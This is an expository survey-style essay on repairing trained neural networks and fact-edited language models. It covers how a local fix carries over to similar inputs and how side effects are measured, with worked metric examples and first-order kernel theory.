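# Generalisation of Repairs in Neural Networks: Whether a Local Fix Carries Over and What Else It Changes

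## What a repair is and what it means for one to carry over

SqueezeNet is a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. It has 18 layers and 727,626 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) cut it down to nine categories. It then classified 93.6% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 18.6% of those in a harder collection covering the same categories. They report that SqueezeNet labelled one of the harder photographs, which shows a fox squirrel, as a sea lion with 99% confidence. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), who assembled the collection, give the same wrong label and confidence in *Natural Adversarial Examples* but attribute them to a different network, ResNet-50, so the exact figure may belong to that network. They also kept only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, so the 18.6% doesn't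 show how often SqueezeNet errs on photographs in general.

Someone who finds such an error usually wants to correct it and keep the rest of the network. A repair is a change to a trained network meant to correct its behaviour on inputs it is known to get wrong. The repair set is the set of inputs, or regions of inputs, on which the repair has to correct that behaviour. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) has much the same scope. It covers methods that start from a trained model and a list of its wrong predictions, and excludes tools that debug the training program.

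Repairing a neural network is harder than correcting a line in a table because the network computes its outputs instead of storing them line by line. It is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers. For a photograph, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels and the outputs are scores, one per category. The highest score decides the label. The network computes these scores through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. In symbols, layer *i* computes v⁽ⁱ⁾ = σ(W⁽ⁱ⁾v⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾), where v⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ holds the numbers from the previous layer, W⁽ⁱ⁾ is the layer's table of weights and σ is the fixed function. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs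 on a large set of labelled examples are mostly right.

A network uses the same weights for every input, so SqueezeNet has none reserved for fox squirrels, let alone for this one. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) point out in *Editable Neural Networks* that in most designs a single prediction depends on all the parameters, so an update that changes one prediction can make others worse. In a small example from *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021), raising one weight from 0.01 to 0.02 corrects a faulty point but makes the network misclassify another that it used to get right. Sinitsin and colleagues measured the effect in a larger network, which sorts small pictures into ten classes, by forcing a new, randomly chosen label onto one test picture at a time. With ordinary gradient descent, a single such change shifted the error rate over the whole test set by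 3.8 percentage points on average.

A repair should therefore fix the known error, fix similar errors, including ones nobody has found, and leave everything else unchanged. Sotoudeh and Thakur call these requirements efficacy, generalisation and locality. A repair can easily meet two of them and fail the third. A lookup table that returns the right label for the one squirrel photograph fixes the known error and changes nothing else, but it does not correct a second photograph of the same squirrel. A network altered to answer "fox squirrel" to everything labels every fox squirrel correctly but mislabels everything else. A repair carries over when it corrects the inputs that share the fault and leaves the rest unchanged.

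### Ways to repair a network

Retraining means repeating the whole training on the original examples plus the faulty ones, now with correct labels. It is slow (days or weeks for SqueezeNet, by Sotoudeh and Thakur's estimate) and it needs the original data, which may be private or lost. The new network can also get inputs wrong that the old one got right.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished network on a smaller set of examples, often little more than the repair set. The procedure repeatedly adjusts each weight by a small amount in the direction that reduces the error on those examples. This takes far less computation than retraining and doesn't require the old data. But training on the old data also preserves the network's existing answers, so without it the network may lose accuracy on inputs unrelated to the fault. Researchers call this loss drawdown.

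Other methods find the weights most closely tied to the error and change only those. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model edited networks that make clinical decisions and removed all 16 of the flaws it had detected while changing a median of three parameters. But changing even one weight can affect outputs across the whole range of inputs, and Fu and Li (2021) object to earlier methods for this reason in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*.

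A patch leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a component that acts only on some inputs, or more strongly on some than on others. The lookup table is the crudest version. *HyperRepair* (2026) describes a much more elaborate patch for language models that have lost general abilities through fine-tuning. A smaller network beside the frozen model computes a correction from the model's internal states, and a factor that depends on the input sets how much of the correction to add.

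These groups overlap, and papers sort methods differently. You et al. classify methods by how much of the network they work on (the whole model, a layer or single neurons), whereas *PRUNE* (2025) distinguishes retraining or fine-tuning, weight modification and patching. Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, is a layer-level repair under the first scheme and a patch under the second.

### What "near" can mean

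A repair should carry over to inputs similar to those in the repair set and leave the network's behaviour on dissimilar inputs unchanged. Both generalisation and locality therefore depend on how similarity is defined.

In the most literal sense, two inputs are close if the numbers that represent them are close. Two photographs are close if their pixels have nearly the same brightness values. This distance is simple to compute but often irrelevant, because moving the camera a little changes many pixels even though the photograph still shows a squirrel.

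A second sense comes from the linear regions of ReLU networks. For any given input, some units pass on their sum and the rest output zero. A linear region is a set of inputs for which the same units are on, so the network computes a single linear function across it. Sotoudeh and Thakur give an example with one input, *x*, and three ReLU units. Between 0 and 1 only one unit is on, and the output is −*x*. Between 1 and 2 a second unit is also on, and the output is −1 throughout. If the weight leading into that second unit is changed from 1 to 2, both the boundary between the regions and the function beyond it change. The unit now switches on at 0.5 instead of 1, and from there up to 2 the output is *x* − 1. At *x* = 1.5 the output moves from −1 to 0.5. At *x* = 0.75, which used to lie in the neighbouring region, it moves from −0.75 to −0.25. At *x* = 0.25 it stays the same.

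Fu and Li build their patch around this kind of nearness. It corrects the output throughout the linear region that contains the faulty input, and its effect fades to zero a short way outside. Each region is small, though it contains infinitely many inputs. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, measured the distance from an input to the nearest border in networks that classify handwritten digits. The distance was a number between roughly 0.4 and 1.5, divided by the number of neurons, which is less than 0.01 for 200 neurons. The region may stretch further in other directions, and these networks were small, but two photographs of one squirrel taken a second apart would almost certainly fall in different regions of a network the size of SqueezeNet.

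Inputs can also be near each other in terms of the network's internal features, the numbers that a middle layer produces for each input. Fu and Li can attach their patch at such a layer. They then lose the guarantee that its effect stays local in the input space, but the repair may extend to undiscovered faulty inputs with similar features.

Finally, two inputs can be alike in what they mean to a person, such as two pictures of the same kind of animal or two wordings of one question. People usually have this sense of likeness in mind when they hope a repair will carry over, and it is the one sense that no formula captures.

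The senses can conflict sharply. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, consider the prompt "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". A person would say that "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" means the same thing and that "The twin city of Portsmouth is" is about a different place. Inside a language model, the Portsmouth prompt is often closer to the original because it shares more of its wording and word order. In the second layer, which the researchers chose because the problem is comparatively mild there, an unrelated prompt with overlapping words was closer than a true paraphrase in 46% of cases for T5-small, compared with 10% for GPT2-XL and 11% for Llama-2-7b, which are both larger models.

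This matters for any patch that uses internal distance to decide when to act. GRACE, for example, stores the features of each corrected prompt and applies the correction when a new prompt's features fall within a set distance of them. After 2,000 corrections on Llama-2-7b, it produced the new answer for every corrected prompt and left 99.7% of unrelated prompts unaffected, but it applied the correction to only 0.2% of paraphrases. A wider distance would catch more paraphrases, but it would also catch the Portsmouth prompt. Methods that change weights have this problem too. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) edited facts in a model's weights and then asked about other, unrelated facts. The model's top answer changed for 56.6% of the prompts worded like the edit and for 49.3% of those worded differently. The difference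 is modest, and the high rate for differently worded prompts is arguably more worrying.

Images can show the opposite mismatch. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a technique that alters a picture so slightly that it looks almost the same, but makes the network's internal features for it resemble those for a quite different picture.

An error similar to the squirrel's might be any other fox squirrel that the network gets wrong, or any animal that it mistakes for a sea lion. Sotoudeh and Thakur could not construct a set of similar images for testing their repair, because the photographs in the collection had no common feature for the repair to pick up. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) proposes that such photographs do share a hidden feature, a dominant texture that tends to match the category the network wrongly chose and clash with the true one. If that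 is right, the errors most similar to the squirrel's are on images with misleading textures, whatever they show, and a repair set made up of squirrels would represent the fault poorly.

### Reasoning from a few failures

Testers see a handful of failures and have to judge from them how the repaired network will behave on untested inputs. These failures are nearly always a sample of a larger set. Suppose an output has to stay within some limit and one input violates it. Fu and Li point out that infinitely many other inputs in the same linear region almost certainly violate it too. Within the region, a small change in the input changes the output only slightly, so unless the faulty output is exactly on the limit, inputs close to the known one also violate it. Correcting only the known input would leave all these other failures in place.

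Inputs in use also drift away from anything the testers had. An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the examples used in training or repair. The collection that the squirrel image came from is an example. Hendrycks and colleagues compared sets of images using a standard statistical distance, on which two ordinary samples of the kind of images SqueezeNet was trained on differ by about 1. Their collection differs from those samples by about 50, yet they estimate that people label it correctly about 90% of the time. Mistakes on such images can also be erratic. Classifiers labelled pictures of one swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. There is no obvious reason to expect a repair built on one of those pictures to fix the others.

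Published scores do not always help with this inference. You and colleagues note that some methods use part of the test set to make the repair, so a good result on that test set reveals little about new inputs. They cite an interview study in which practitioners said they did not use repair methods because they distrusted the reported effectiveness and feared damage to properties that nobody had checked. That fear looks justified. When You and colleagues ran 16 methods under the same conditions, none was best at fixing errors while also improving accuracy and preserving robustness, fairness and compatibility with the old model's correct answers.

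Even a careful test can miss rare damage. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* reports 16 repairs, 14 of which turned no correct decision into a wrong one in the main test of about 420,000 requests. A further search, which ran about 20 million requests against each repair, found that two of those 14 had each made one correct decision wrong.

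## How reach and side effects are measured

Suppose a network gets 900 of 1,000 test inputs right, and a repair corrects 60 of the 100 errors but breaks 50 of the inputs that used to come out right. Accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, but this figure alone does not show that one in eighteen of the previously correct answers is now wrong.

*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) distinguishes two demands that customers may make of a repair. The looser one is that overall accuracy must not fall, and the stricter one is that no input of the repaired class may go from right to wrong. The repair above meets the looser demand but fails the stricter one if any of the 50 broken inputs belongs to that class.

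### Counting corrected and broken inputs

Each test input belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether the network's answer is right before and after the repair. In the example, the answer is right both times for 850 inputs, goes from wrong to right for 60, goes from right to wrong for 50, and is wrong both times for 40. The usual measures for classifiers divide these counts by different totals.

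| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | (corrected − broken) / all inputs | +1 point |
| Repair rate | corrected / inputs wrong before | 60% |
| Break rate | broken / inputs right before | 5.6% |
| Negative flip rate | broken / all inputs | 5% |

*Arachne* (2019) and *NeuRecover* (2022), which each present a method for adjusting a few suspect weights, use the repair rate and the break rate. A paper by You and colleagues uses the repair rate and the negative flip rate. Its printed formula for the repair rate divides by all test inputs, which would give 6% in the example, but the paper's results cannot come from that formula. It reports a repair rate above 70% for a network that classifies handwritten digits with 97.90% accuracy. Only 2.1% of that network's inputs are errors, so the printed formula could give at most 2.1%. The results fit if the denominator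 is the number of original errors. Repairing 70% of those errors corrects about 1.5% of all inputs, and subtracting the negative flip rate of 0.39% leaves a gain of about 1.1 points, close to the reported improvement of 1.18%.

A repair rate is a share of the inputs a network originally got wrong, while a negative flip rate is a share of all inputs, so the two percentages cannot be compared directly. You and colleagues report that Editable Training, the method of Sinitsin and colleagues, fixed 36.49% of faults and had a negative flip rate of about 12.4%. The figures appear to come from a network that originally got 34.46% of its test inputs wrong. If so, the method corrected about 12.6% of all test inputs and broke about 12.4%. It therefore introduced nearly as many errors as it fixed, rather than one for every three, as a direct comparison of the reported percentages would suggest.

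The break rate can mislead in the same way, because correct inputs usually far outnumber errors. In *RepTran*, Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) repaired a network that sorts pictures into 100 classes and gets 9,118 of 10,000 test pictures right. Their best case corrected 95.2% of the targeted errors and broke 0.9% of the correct pictures. There were only 21 targeted errors, so the repair fixed about 20 pictures and broke about 82. The target was a single kind of mistake, one class taken for another, and the repair rate leaves out the network's other 861 errors. Overall accuracy fell unless the repair also corrected about 60 of those. The repair rate is also unstable when there are few targets. Two of their 18 benchmarks have just eight targeted errors in the test set, so each picture changes the rate by 12.5 points.

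A repair rate also depends on which errors it counts. *Arachne* counts the faulty inputs given to the repair method, so its repair rate measures what this field otherwise calls efficacy. Ishimoto and colleagues use the same formula but count errors of the same kind in a separate test set, so their repair rate, unlike *Arachne*'s, measures whether a fix generalises.

Sotoudeh and Thakur keep these questions apart by using three sets of inputs: the repair set R, a generalisation set G of similar inputs outside R, and a drawdown set D of dissimilar ones. If A(f, S) is the accuracy of network f on set S, and f′ is the repaired version of f, then

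- efficacy = A(f′, R)
- generalisation gain = A(f′, G) − A(f, G)
- drawdown = A(f, D) − A(f′, D).

Efficacy doesn't measure reach, since a lookup table scores 100% on it. The other two measures are differences in accuracy, so newly corrected inputs offset newly broken ones. If the 1,000 inputs in the example were a drawdown set, the drawdown would be −1 point, which would count as a slight improvement even though 50 inputs broke.

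This cancelling does not happen when each set holds only inputs the network got wrong before the repair, or only inputs it got right. In their test on an aircraft collision-avoidance network, Sotoudeh and Thakur filled the generalisation set with 5,466 points that the network got wrong and the drawdown set with 5,466 that it got right. The generalisation gain is the repair rate on the first set, and the drawdown is the break rate on the second. For the squirrel photographs they used an ordinary validation set, some of which the network already got wrong, so the drawdown there is net of any repairs.

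### Measuring how far the outputs move

All the measures so far look only at whether the top label is right. A repair can also change the scores behind the label, for instance by cutting the network's confidence in a correct answer from 99% to 51%, and none of these counts would register it. Fu and Li therefore measure the change in the outputs themselves. Their norm difference on a set S is

ND(S) = (1/|S|) Σ ‖f′(x) − f(x)‖, summed over the inputs x in S.

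The bars stand for the size of the change. Fu and Li compute it both as the largest change in any one output (at most 1 in their experiments) and as the square root of the sum of the squared changes (at most √2).

They take this average twice, once over ordinary training and test data, nearly all of which lies outside the patched regions, and once over random points in or near those regions. They define locality by the inside average but use the outside average when discussing their results. The outside average makes more sense as a measure of locality, because a repair has to change the outputs inside the region to work.

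A norm difference measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a shift of 0.3 may correct an answer, make a correct one wrong, or leave the label unchanged. It is also an average over inputs, so it is 0.001 both when the output for one input in 1,000 changes by the maximum of 1 and the rest stay fixed, and when the output for every input changes by 0.001.

For repairs of whole regions, Fu and Li add a measure that they call the negative side effect:

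negative side effect = correct regions that become incorrect / regions correct before the repair.

This measure of side effects covers only linear regions outside the patched area. A region is correct if every input in it meets the stated requirement, so a single region covers infinitely many inputs, which no set of test points can do. The result still depends on which regions the tester lists. Fu and Li repaired an aircraft network's advice for an intruder approaching from the left and looked for damage in 79 correct regions where the intruder approaches from the right, so they would have missed damage anywhere else. The measure also gives every region equal weight, regardless of its size or how often an aircraft encounters the inputs in it.

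### Measures for edited facts

Fact editing changes one of a language model's answers. The tester then has to ask about the edited fact, the same fact reworded, facts that should stay the same, and facts that should change as a consequence. Each score is the share of test questions on which the edited model gives the required answer.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give a typical test entry in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. The edit makes the model answer "To whom was Grete Stern married?" with "Horacio Coppola". Success on that exact prompt measures the edit's efficacy, which they call reliability. They test generalisation with the rephrased question "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" and locality by asking when the clock tower in London was built, which the model should still answer with 1859.

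The clock tower has nothing to do with Grete Stern, so it makes an easy test of locality. A harder one uses neighbouring facts. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, illustrate it with an edit that moves Watts Humphrey's workplace from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Mike also works at the Illinois institute, and the edit should not move him. The usual score counts Mike's fact as intact if

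P′(old answer | question about Mike) > P′(new answer | question about Mike),

where P′ is the probability that the edited model gives to an answer. This catches an edit that drags Mike along to Massachusetts. It misses one that makes the model name a third university, so long as Illinois still ranks above Massachusetts.

Implied facts are the hardest to test well. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) describes six kinds of question that the RippleEdits dataset uses for them. If an edit makes Keir Starmer the prime minister of the United Kingdom, the answers to four kinds should change. Some questions build on the new fact (in what year was the British prime minister born?), and some reach it through another fact (who leads the government of the country whose capital is London?). Others use a different name for the country, or follow from the edit by logic, just as someone's brother must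 himself have a sibling. The answers to the other two kinds should stay the same. One kind asks for other facts about the same subject, such as the country's capital. The other covers questions with several correct answers, such as who someone's three children are when the edit concerns only one of them.

A model can answer such a question correctly without drawing the implication. Liu, Durrett and Choi found that the answers to 31.9% of the test questions appeared word for word in the edit, so a model could copy them. They report those questions separately. A model can also absorb the edit and still answer wrongly because it lacks a background fact. For example, it can't name the prime minister's sibling if it never knew who Starmer's siblings are. The original RippleEdits procedure drops questions whose background facts the model lacks. This is fairer to each model, but it means different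 models face different questions. Liu, Durrett and Choi gave every model the same questions, which makes the scores comparable across models but probably lower.

### Comparing with the truth or with the old model

Locality means that behaviour stays unchanged, but many tests of it compare the edited model's answers with a list of true answers. These tests can mislead when the model did not know the answers before the edit. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested an unedited Llama-3 model on 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, a standard dataset, and found that only about a third of its answers were consistent with the dataset's. On the remaining questions, a wrong answer after the edit could mean either that the edit destroyed the fact or that the model never knew it.

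They propose comparing the edited model with the unedited one instead. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities that the two models give to the next token after the question:

KL = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / P′(t)], summed over all tokens t.

This measure is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Because the number is hard to interpret, Liu, Xu and colleagues add the top-k overlap, the share of the old model's k most likely tokens that are still among the new model's k most likely. With k = 1, this is the share of questions on which the most likely next token is unchanged.

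How large the side effects appear depends considerably on the measure. Liu, Xu and colleagues edited 2,000 facts at once and repeated the experiment while gradually reducing the penalty that protects other knowledge to a ten-thousandth of its initial strength. The neighbour score, the usual measure, was 89.3% before any edit and fell only from 89.7% to 87.1% as the penalty weakened. The top-1 overlap fell from 95.4% to 74.1% over the same range, so the model with the weakest protection began its answer differently on about a quarter of the questions.

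It is unclear how much of that is damage. A model that switches from "MIT" to "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" has changed its first token but kept its knowledge. Both new measures also cover only the first token, a limit that Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They judged the measures partly by how closely each one followed the strength of the protective penalty, which limits all change, harmful or not. The overlap is therefore better evidence that an edit left a model unchanged than that it did harm.

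### Who chooses the similar and the unrelated inputs

Researchers choose the inputs for the generalisation and drawdown sets themselves, since no formula determines them, and the choice can decide the result. Sotoudeh and Thakur report no generalisation score for the squirrel photographs because they had no set of similar images. For handwritten digits blurred by artificial fog, they used 10,000 other foggy digits as the generalisation set and the same 10,000 digits without the fog as the drawdown set.

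Those clear digits in the drawdown set are sensible to protect, but they resemble inputs that the repair was already protecting. Each item in the repair set was a line from a clear digit to its foggy version, and the repair had to give the right label along the whole line, including the clear end. Digits with some other flaw, such as a smear or a tilt, might have shown more damage.

*Neuron Patching* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2023) treats prompts for code-writing language models as similar if the model currently ranks the same token first, such as "=" or "for". This sorts its 450 prompts into 15 groups. After a repair that promotes "+" over "=" on one prompt, the other prompts in that group count as related and prompts from the other groups count as unrelated. A good repair should greatly change the gap in probability between the two tokens on related prompts and hardly change it on unrelated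 ones. But the benchmark pairs each crafted prompt with three different target tokens, and it is hard to see how all three could be correct. High generalisation here means that the change spreads to similar prompts, whether or not it improves them.

Gu and colleagues then divide the generalisation score by the specificity score (the change on unrelated prompts) to judge the balance between them. Such a ratio favours very small repairs. A repair that changes the output by 0.1 on related prompts and 0.001 on unrelated ones scores 100, while one that changes it by 0.5 and 0.01 scores 50, though many users would prefer the second.

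### Leaks between repair and test

A test of generalisation needs inputs that played no part in the repair. If the repaired inputs are also used for testing, the score mixes efficacy with generalisation, and usually nobody can separate them afterwards. Fu and Li's experiment on handwritten digits is simple enough to separate them. They took faulty inputs from the standard test set of 10,000 digits, repaired them, and measured accuracy on that same test set. Accuracy rose from 98.0% to 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% and 99.0% after repairs of 10, 20, 50 and 100 inputs. Correcting 10 digits out of 10,000 adds 0.1 percentage points, and correcting 100 adds 1 point, so the repaired inputs alone account for the whole rise. The figures are good evidence that the repair did no net harm to the other digits, but they don't show that it helped any of them.

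Leakage can also happen indirectly, when a researcher builds the repair from separate data but tries several versions and keeps the one that does best on the test set. Part of that version's score then comes from luck with those particular inputs. You et al. guard against both problems by splitting the data four ways. For handwritten digits, they used 54,000 images for training, 6,000 for choosing among versions of the repaired network, 5,000 for making the repair, and 5,000 only for the final score.

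When researchers edit facts in a model, the test itself often leaks the correct answer. Many studies use a procedure called teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks the model's prediction for each next token. Suppose the edited model answers "Pablo" where it should say "Horacio". The tester marks that token wrong, supplies "Horacio" anyway, and gives credit if the model continues with "Coppola". The tester also stops the model at the length of the correct answer, so the test misses any nonsense that would have followed. The model gets neither kind of help in actual use. Yang and colleagues report an average success rate of 38.5% when edited models had to answer without this help, compared with about 96% in earlier studies.

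Teacher forcing inflates locality scores as well. On the ZsRE questions that the unedited Llama-3 model could not answer, Liu, Xu and colleagues still measured a token accuracy of 37.6%. Much of this probably comes from fluency, because "Institute of Technology" is a good guess after "Massachusetts" whatever the question was.

### What a finite sample leaves open

If a repaired network makes no errors on n randomly drawn inputs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate p. The main test of the repaired clinical networks described earlier ran about 420,000 requests per repair. If those had been a random sample, a test with no errors would still have allowed about seven broken decisions per million. The bound holds only for inputs from the same source as the sample, and the inputs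 a network receives in use change over time.

A test sample gives no bound on how a network behaves in a region that contains no test points. For example, a patch like Fu and Li's, which acts on one small region, could be built to give a wrong answer and placed in a gap between the test inputs. The network would then be wrong throughout that region, but every measure computed from those inputs would stay the same.

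Some repairs are meant to cover a whole line or region of inputs, which contains infinitely many points. In the foggy-digit experiment, each line contains an image for every density of fog. Fine-tuning can train on only a sample of these images, and Sotoudeh and Thakur note that a network can classify every sampled image correctly and still misclassify images in between.

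## Theory: why a change at one input alters others

A training step to correct a network's output on one input also changes its outputs on others, because the network uses the same weights for every input. If the step is small, basic calculus gives the size of each change.

### The first-order rule

Take one output of a network, f(x, w), where x is the input and w is the list of weights. The weight gradient ∇f(x) has one entry per weight: the rate at which the output at x changes as that weight changes. A step of gradient descent on x replaces w with

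w⁺ = w − η L′ ∇f(x),

where η is the step size and L′ is the rate at which the error at x changes with the output. Each weight moves in proportion to its influence on the output at x. To find the effect at another input x′, multiply each weight's movement by its influence on the output at x′ and add up the products:

f(x′, w⁺) − f(x′, w) ≈ −η L′ ⟨∇f(x′), ∇f(x)⟩.

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and sums the results. The inner product of two inputs' weight gradients is called the neural tangent kernel. Putting x in place of x′ gives the change at x itself, and dividing one change by the other removes the step size and the error:

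change at x′ / change at x ≈ ⟨∇f(x′), ∇f(x)⟩ / ‖∇f(x)‖².

In a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input. Suppose a gradient step on x = (1, 0) raises the output there by 1. The step adds 1 to w₁ and leaves w₂ unchanged, so the output at x′ = (0.8, 0.6) rises by 0.8 and the output at x″ = (0, 1) does not change. At (5, 0), which is further from x than x′ or x″, the output rises by 5.

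The rule gives the size of the change at x′ but not whether the change is desirable. The rise of 0.8 is generalisation if x′ has the same fault as x, and a side effect if the output at x′ was already right.

### Why networks are more local than linear models

He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, call a classifier locally elastic if a training step on one input changes its output a lot on similar inputs and only a little on dissimilar ones. Linear models lack this property, as the point (5, 0) shows. For a network with one layer of ReLU units and random weights, He and Su show that the ratio above is approximately

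[(x·x′ + 1) / (‖x‖² + 1)] × (units on for both inputs / units on for x).

The first factor is the ratio that a linear model with a constant term would give. The second is the share of x's active units that are also active for x′, since a unit that is inactive for x′ passes on no change. For the inputs above, the first factor is 0.9 at x′ and 0.5 at x″. With random weights, about 86% of the units that are active for x are also active for x′, and 67% are also active for x″. The ratios therefore fall to about 0.77 and 0.33, with the larger reduction at the less similar input.

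He and Su then trained networks to separate two classes of artificial points. For pairs of points in the same class, they measured how far a training step on one point moved the output at the other, and compared this with the distance between the points along the shape that the class forms. The correlations were −0.97 and −0.92 on two datasets, so influence fell steadily with distance. In networks of the same size without the ReLU, the correlations were −0.48 and −0.14.

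Results on real images were less clear. He and Su trained a network to distinguish 5s and 8s, treated as a single class, from other digits, and measured how much a training step on each image changed the outputs for the others. Sorting the images into two groups by these influences separated the 5s from the 8s with 75.9% accuracy, compared with 50.4% for sorting by pixels, where 50% is chance. On 3s and 5s, the same procedure was 50.3% accurate, compared with 69.0% for pixels. For six pairs of classes in small colour photographs, such as cats and birds, the best of four variants reached between 54% and 63%. The sorting method may explain some of this low accuracy, but the results give little reason to expect that correcting the network on one cat image would mainly affect other cat images.

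### Where the approximation breaks down

The one-input network of Sotoudeh and Thakur, described earlier, shows how the rule can fail when a step is large. Raising one weight, w, from 1 to 2 changed the output at both x = 1.5 and x = 0.75. The rule predicts the change at x = 1.5 exactly, because the unit that w feeds is already on there.

At x = 0.75 the unit is initially off, so the gradient for w is zero and the rule predicts no change, yet the output rises by 0.5. The unit switches on at x = 1/w, and this edge passes 0.75 when w reaches 1.33. The output at 0.75 stays the same until then and rises as w increases further. A weight like w controls both the edge of a region and the function inside it. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this double role coupling and avoid it with a decoupled network, whose edges stay fixed during the repair.

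A second problem is that a repair usually takes many steps, and the kernel can change after each one. The kernel does stay nearly fixed throughout training in a sufficiently wide network with suitable random starting weights and a small step size, as *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes. But a repair starts from a trained network, whose weights are no longer random.

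*Label-Aware Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) reports that models trained with the fixed kernel are far less locally elastic than real networks, though more so than linear models. The fixed kernel would therefore overestimate how widely a correction spreads. However, *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that in networks trained to predict numbers, the relative influence of one point on others changed rapidly at first and later stayed large. If repaired networks behave in the same way, a repair begins in the later, less local phase. For image classifiers, the same paper used a different measure and found that updates mostly changed predictions within the class of the training example.

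For a large network, the theory gives the effect of the next small training step on the output for any input whose gradient is known. It gives no useful bound on the total effect of a thousand steps, because the effect of each step depends on the kernel at that step, and finding that kernel generally requires running the training. It also doesn't identify the untested inputs whose outputs will change most.

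### What fine-tuning spreads in a language model

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, make a weaker assumption than a fixed kernel. They suppose only that the relative influence of one training example on the others stays fairly stable, and they checked this on handwritten digits and on language models. For a model that outputs probabilities π, their version of the rule is

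change in log π at x′ ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x),

with an error that grows with the square of the step size. G is the gap between the model's current probabilities at x and the right answer. K is the kernel for the scores behind the probabilities, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. As the model learns an example, G shrinks. When a picture of a 4 gets the label "4" with probability 0.3, the gap on that label is 0.7. At a probability of 0.99 it is only 0.01, so further steps on that picture have little effect anywhere.

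Training a network on a picture of a 4 raises the probability of "4" for other pictures of 4s, as it should, but also for pictures of 9s, which the network processes similarly. Ren and Sutherland saw the same mutual effect between 5s and 3s and between 8s and 5s.

They then fine-tuned six open language models, from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each run used 5,000 training questions with preferred answers. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability that the model gave to several kinds of response on 500 of those questions:

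- The preferred answer rose throughout.
- Rephrasings of it, which the model never saw, rose slightly and then fell. At first the kernel pulled them up along with the trained answer. Later that pull weakened, and the trained answer took probability away from them.
- Random strings of English words fell from the start.
- Preferred answers to other training questions rose steadily, even though they did not answer the question asked.

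When answers to other questions become more likely, a user would notice, because the model may reply to one question with material from the answer to another. Ren and Sutherland propose this side effect as a cause of some of the false statements that models make after fine-tuning.

Ren and Sutherland also measured how strongly training on one kind of response affected the others. Responses written by ChatGPT influenced each other strongly, even when their meanings were very different. They suggest that the models detect phrases ChatGPT uses often. Theory predicts that a correction spreads to inputs the network treats as similar, and here that similarity apparently depended more on style than on content. A developer who has a chatbot write all the corrected answers for a repair set might therefore spread the chatbot's style more reliably than the correction.

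A repair that pushes down a wrong answer can also push down other answers. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and a training step lowers the score of C. If the step has size 1 and is taken directly on the scores, C falls to about 0.2%, B falls to about 4%, and A rises to about 96%. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Most of the lost probability goes to the answer that was already most likely, whether or not it is right, and the effect is worst when the rejected answer was unlikely to begin with.

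They found the same pattern in direct preference optimisation, a form of fine-tuning that raises the probability of a preferred answer and lowers that of a rejected one. Over eight passes through the data, the log-probability of the tokens the model already ranked first rose from −113 to −63. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by less, from −130 to −90. During preference training, the probability of nearly every other response they tracked fell, including the preferred one. Training the model on both answers first, so that the rejected one was no longer unlikely, weakened the effect.

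### Facts that share the same units

Many fact-editing methods calculate the new weights directly instead of taking gradient steps, but a similar inner product governs their side effects. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, start from a common simplification that treats one layer's weight table W as a memory. Each fact has a key k, the numbers that reach the layer when the prompt mentions the fact, and the layer returns a value v = Wk. If an edit changes the value for key k₁ by δ, the value for another key k₂ changes by

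p δ, where p = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁).

The matrix C describes how the model's keys are distributed, and C⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions that many keys share. Without this adjustment, p would be the ratio from the linear example, 0.8 for x′ and 0 for x″. The other fact stays unchanged only if p is zero, that is, when the adjusted keys are at right angles.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. Three units can represent three features without overlap, but to represent six, the network must use directions that overlap a little. Researchers call this superposition.

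Hu and colleagues computed p for many pairs of facts in the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families, and found overlap in every layer they examined. Most values were close to zero, but the distribution had heavy tails, so an edit should leave most facts nearly unchanged and alter a few considerably. Keys were closer to being at right angles to each other in larger models. They conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason models break down after many successive edits. However, their formula gives the exact shift only in the output of a single linear layer, and whether the model's answer changes depends on the layers above.

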